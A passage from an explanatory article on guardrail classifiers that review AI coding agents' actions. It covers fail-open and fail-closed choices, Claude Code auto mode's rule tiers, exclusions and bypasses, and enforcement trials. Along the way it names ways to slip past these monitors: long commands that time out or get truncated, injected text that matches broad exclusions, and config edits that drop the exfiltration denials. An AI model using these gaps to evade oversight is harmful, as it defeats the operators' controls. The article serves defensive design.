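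Better wording reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. Jev's interruptions also fell from 15 to 4 on 60 harmless actions from new scenarios. But AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, and their labels followed the same detailed boundaries that the new wording spelled out. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving Jev the labellers' definition.

The harmless test set is also too small to establish a very low interruption rate. Even if Jev had interrupted none of the 252 actions, the upper bound on its interruption rate would have been about 1.2%. Interruptions could be rarer in ordinary work because the dataset deliberately includes harmless calls that resemble dangerous ones, but confirming this would require a log of ordinary work.

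Beno applied the same 0.5 threshold to every rule and left other values as an open question, though the cost rule implies that the threshold should differ between rules. A rule's history can also determine its response. For example, a company might block credential sharing from the first week while it is still logging file replacements.

### When the check gives no answer

An operator who turns on blocking must also decide what happens when the classifier fails. Speakeasy lets the administrator choose whether each policy that uses a language model fails open or fails closed. When its classifier fails, Agent Approve asks the user what to do.

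Random failures make little difference, whether the check fails closed or open. Suppose the check fails on one call in 1,000 and otherwise has the error rates Anthropic reports for Claude Code's full classifier. Failing closed would raise the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, while failing open would raise the miss rate from 17% to 17.1%.

Real failures are often not random. If the guardrail fails closed, blocking actions it cannot check, a server outage can stop every job for an hour. If it fails open, allowing those actions, an attacker may be able to cause the failure, for example with a command so long that the check times out. Failing closed therefore suits irreversible actions, and failing open suits actions that are easy to undo.

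Anthropic made failing closed easier in November 2026. On November 3, it gave developers who write their own checks with its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an option to block an action when the check itself fails. Without that option, the action goes ahead. On November 6, it changed auto mode for some sessions with telemetry or feature flags turned off. In those sessions, if Anthropic's server can't check a call, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call instead of falling back to its built-in classifier. Sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry didn't change.

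A classifier that reads only part of a command still returns a normal verdict, which doesn't trigger a fail-closed setting. When Beno kept only the first 16 kilobytes of longer actions, ten models that had caught every violation in the full versions caught only 65.2%. He had only 20 such actions, so the exact figure is uncertain. The software has to check the length itself and treat an oversized command as an error.

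### Exceptions that outlive their reasons

People wrongly blocked by a guardrail need a way to continue their work without switching it off. In Speakeasy's product, a blocked user can request a bypass for a single policy or, if the block was for an unapproved tool server, for that server. An administrator approves or denies the request and can revoke an approval later. The policy still applies to everyone else. But if the administrator approves a tool server from a different page of the product, everyone the policy covers gets access to it.

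A bypass applies to a person or a resource, while an exclusion changes what the rule detects. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied what happened to exclusions over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. For example, one rule raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks. Microsoft Defender upgrades kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts.

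An automated test found 1,642 changes that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They suggest that an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt someone to reconsider it. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a technique as on rules with backups. However, the first group contained only 71 exclusions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

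An old exclusion may still be correct, and the study doesn't show how many had become mistakes. But an attacker could easily use some of them. For 64.1% of the excluded file paths, someone with no special privileges could run a matching program by choosing the right file name. An agent guardrail that ignored any command mentioning a test folder would have the same weakness, because an injected instruction can mention the folder too.

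Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend reviewing the broad, easily matched exclusions first, which made up 12.3% of the path values. They would leave alone the 18.4% that named a specific file and required special privileges to exploit. An operator could also run a second copy of each rule, without its exclusions, in log-only mode. The copy would record what the exclusions hide and would not interrupt anyone's work.

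### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code's auto mode was also opt-in at first, but turning it on both added blocks and removed permission prompts. The opt-in therefore protected users from actions they had not reviewed at least as much as from wrongful blocks.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported in March that auto mode was available on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch version was a research preview, and developers working in a terminal had to enable it with a command before they could select it. In early June, Anthropic (2026) extended it to customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, who could opt in by changing a setting.

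Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reported in July that cloud customers no longer needed this opt-in to select auto mode, though their sessions didn't start in it. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen another default might get a single prompt asking whether to switch. Enterprise, API and cloud customers still had to opt in, and Anthropic said it wanted to give their administrators time to review the change.

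By late November, that exception had ended. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan and cloud provider. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode, though their users can switch. Scripts that run Claude Code without a user also start in manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it. Developers therefore still have to opt in to auto mode for unattended jobs, which have the most to gain from an automatic reviewer.

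With the August change, Anthropic also described hard denials, which a user can't approve from within auto mode. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside server. A user who really wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic arranges the classifier's rules in four tiers:

| Tier | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hard denial | Blocks the action whatever the user says |
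| Soft denial | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request applies |
| Allow rule | Makes an exception to a soft denial |
| Explicit request | Overrides a soft denial if the user described the exact action |

A company can add its own rules to the first three tiers, but a developer on its staff can override the company's soft denials with a personal allow rule. For an action that must never happen, Anthropic tells administrators to use a separate permission rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

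Adding a rule can also remove protection by accident. If an administrator writes a new list of hard denials and leaves out the placeholder for the built-in ones, the new list replaces them, including the rule against data exfiltration. Leaving the placeholder out of the list of soft denials removes the built-in rules against force-pushing and production deployments. Anthropic provides a command that prints the rules in effect, which an administrator should run after every edit.

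False positives are worse with a hard denial because the user can't clear it by explaining. By default, the classifier treats everything outside the project folder and its linked repositories as external, which may include a company's own storage. Anthropic suggests that organisations start with the defaults, list their main code hosts and internal services, and add the rest as blocks occur. Companies that follow this advice have no log-only period first, so they discover many false positives when blocks interrupt work. Claude Code can reduce the problem by drafting the list from the servers and storage the agent used in recent sessions.

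### The risk that blocking never starts

The Speakeasy, Cisco and AWS manuals don't report how many customers move from logging to blocking, so they don't show how often a log-only trial becomes permanent. Some trials probably do, because a wrongful block produces a specific complaint, and whoever turned on the rule will get the blame. When a harmful action goes ahead in log-only mode, people are more likely to blame the agent or its user. SigmaHQ's long-lived exclusions also suggest that teams seldom revisit a setting once it stops bothering them.

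Auto mode's move from opt-in to default is weak evidence that other guardrails will make the same change. Users had a reason to want auto mode because it removed prompts. Turning on enforcement for a log-only guardrail can only add interruptions, since logging alone interrupts nobody.

The earlier example gives a rough estimate of the harm from delaying enforcement. With 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, log-only mode results in 10,000 units of harm. Blocking with Claude Code's full classifier reduces the total to about 2,100, with 1,700 from missed dangerous calls and 400 from false positives. Collecting another 3,000 calls before enforcing would therefore add about 2,400 units of harm, and a trial that never ended would add that much again every 3,000 calls.

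With the same costs and error rates, logging is better than blocking when fewer than about 1 call in 21,000 is dangerous. Some policies should stay in log-only mode for this reason, but someone should make that decision from the evidence.

Before the trial begins, an operator can make that decision harder to avoid by setting terms such as an end date, a maximum rate of wrongful blocks and a named person to decide. Operators can enforce exact rules that cover irreversible actions after a much shorter wait, because the false positives are easy to predict and a miss would do serious damage. AWS also lets customers move an active policy back to log-only without deleting it, so an operator who enforces a rule too early can reverse the decision within seconds.
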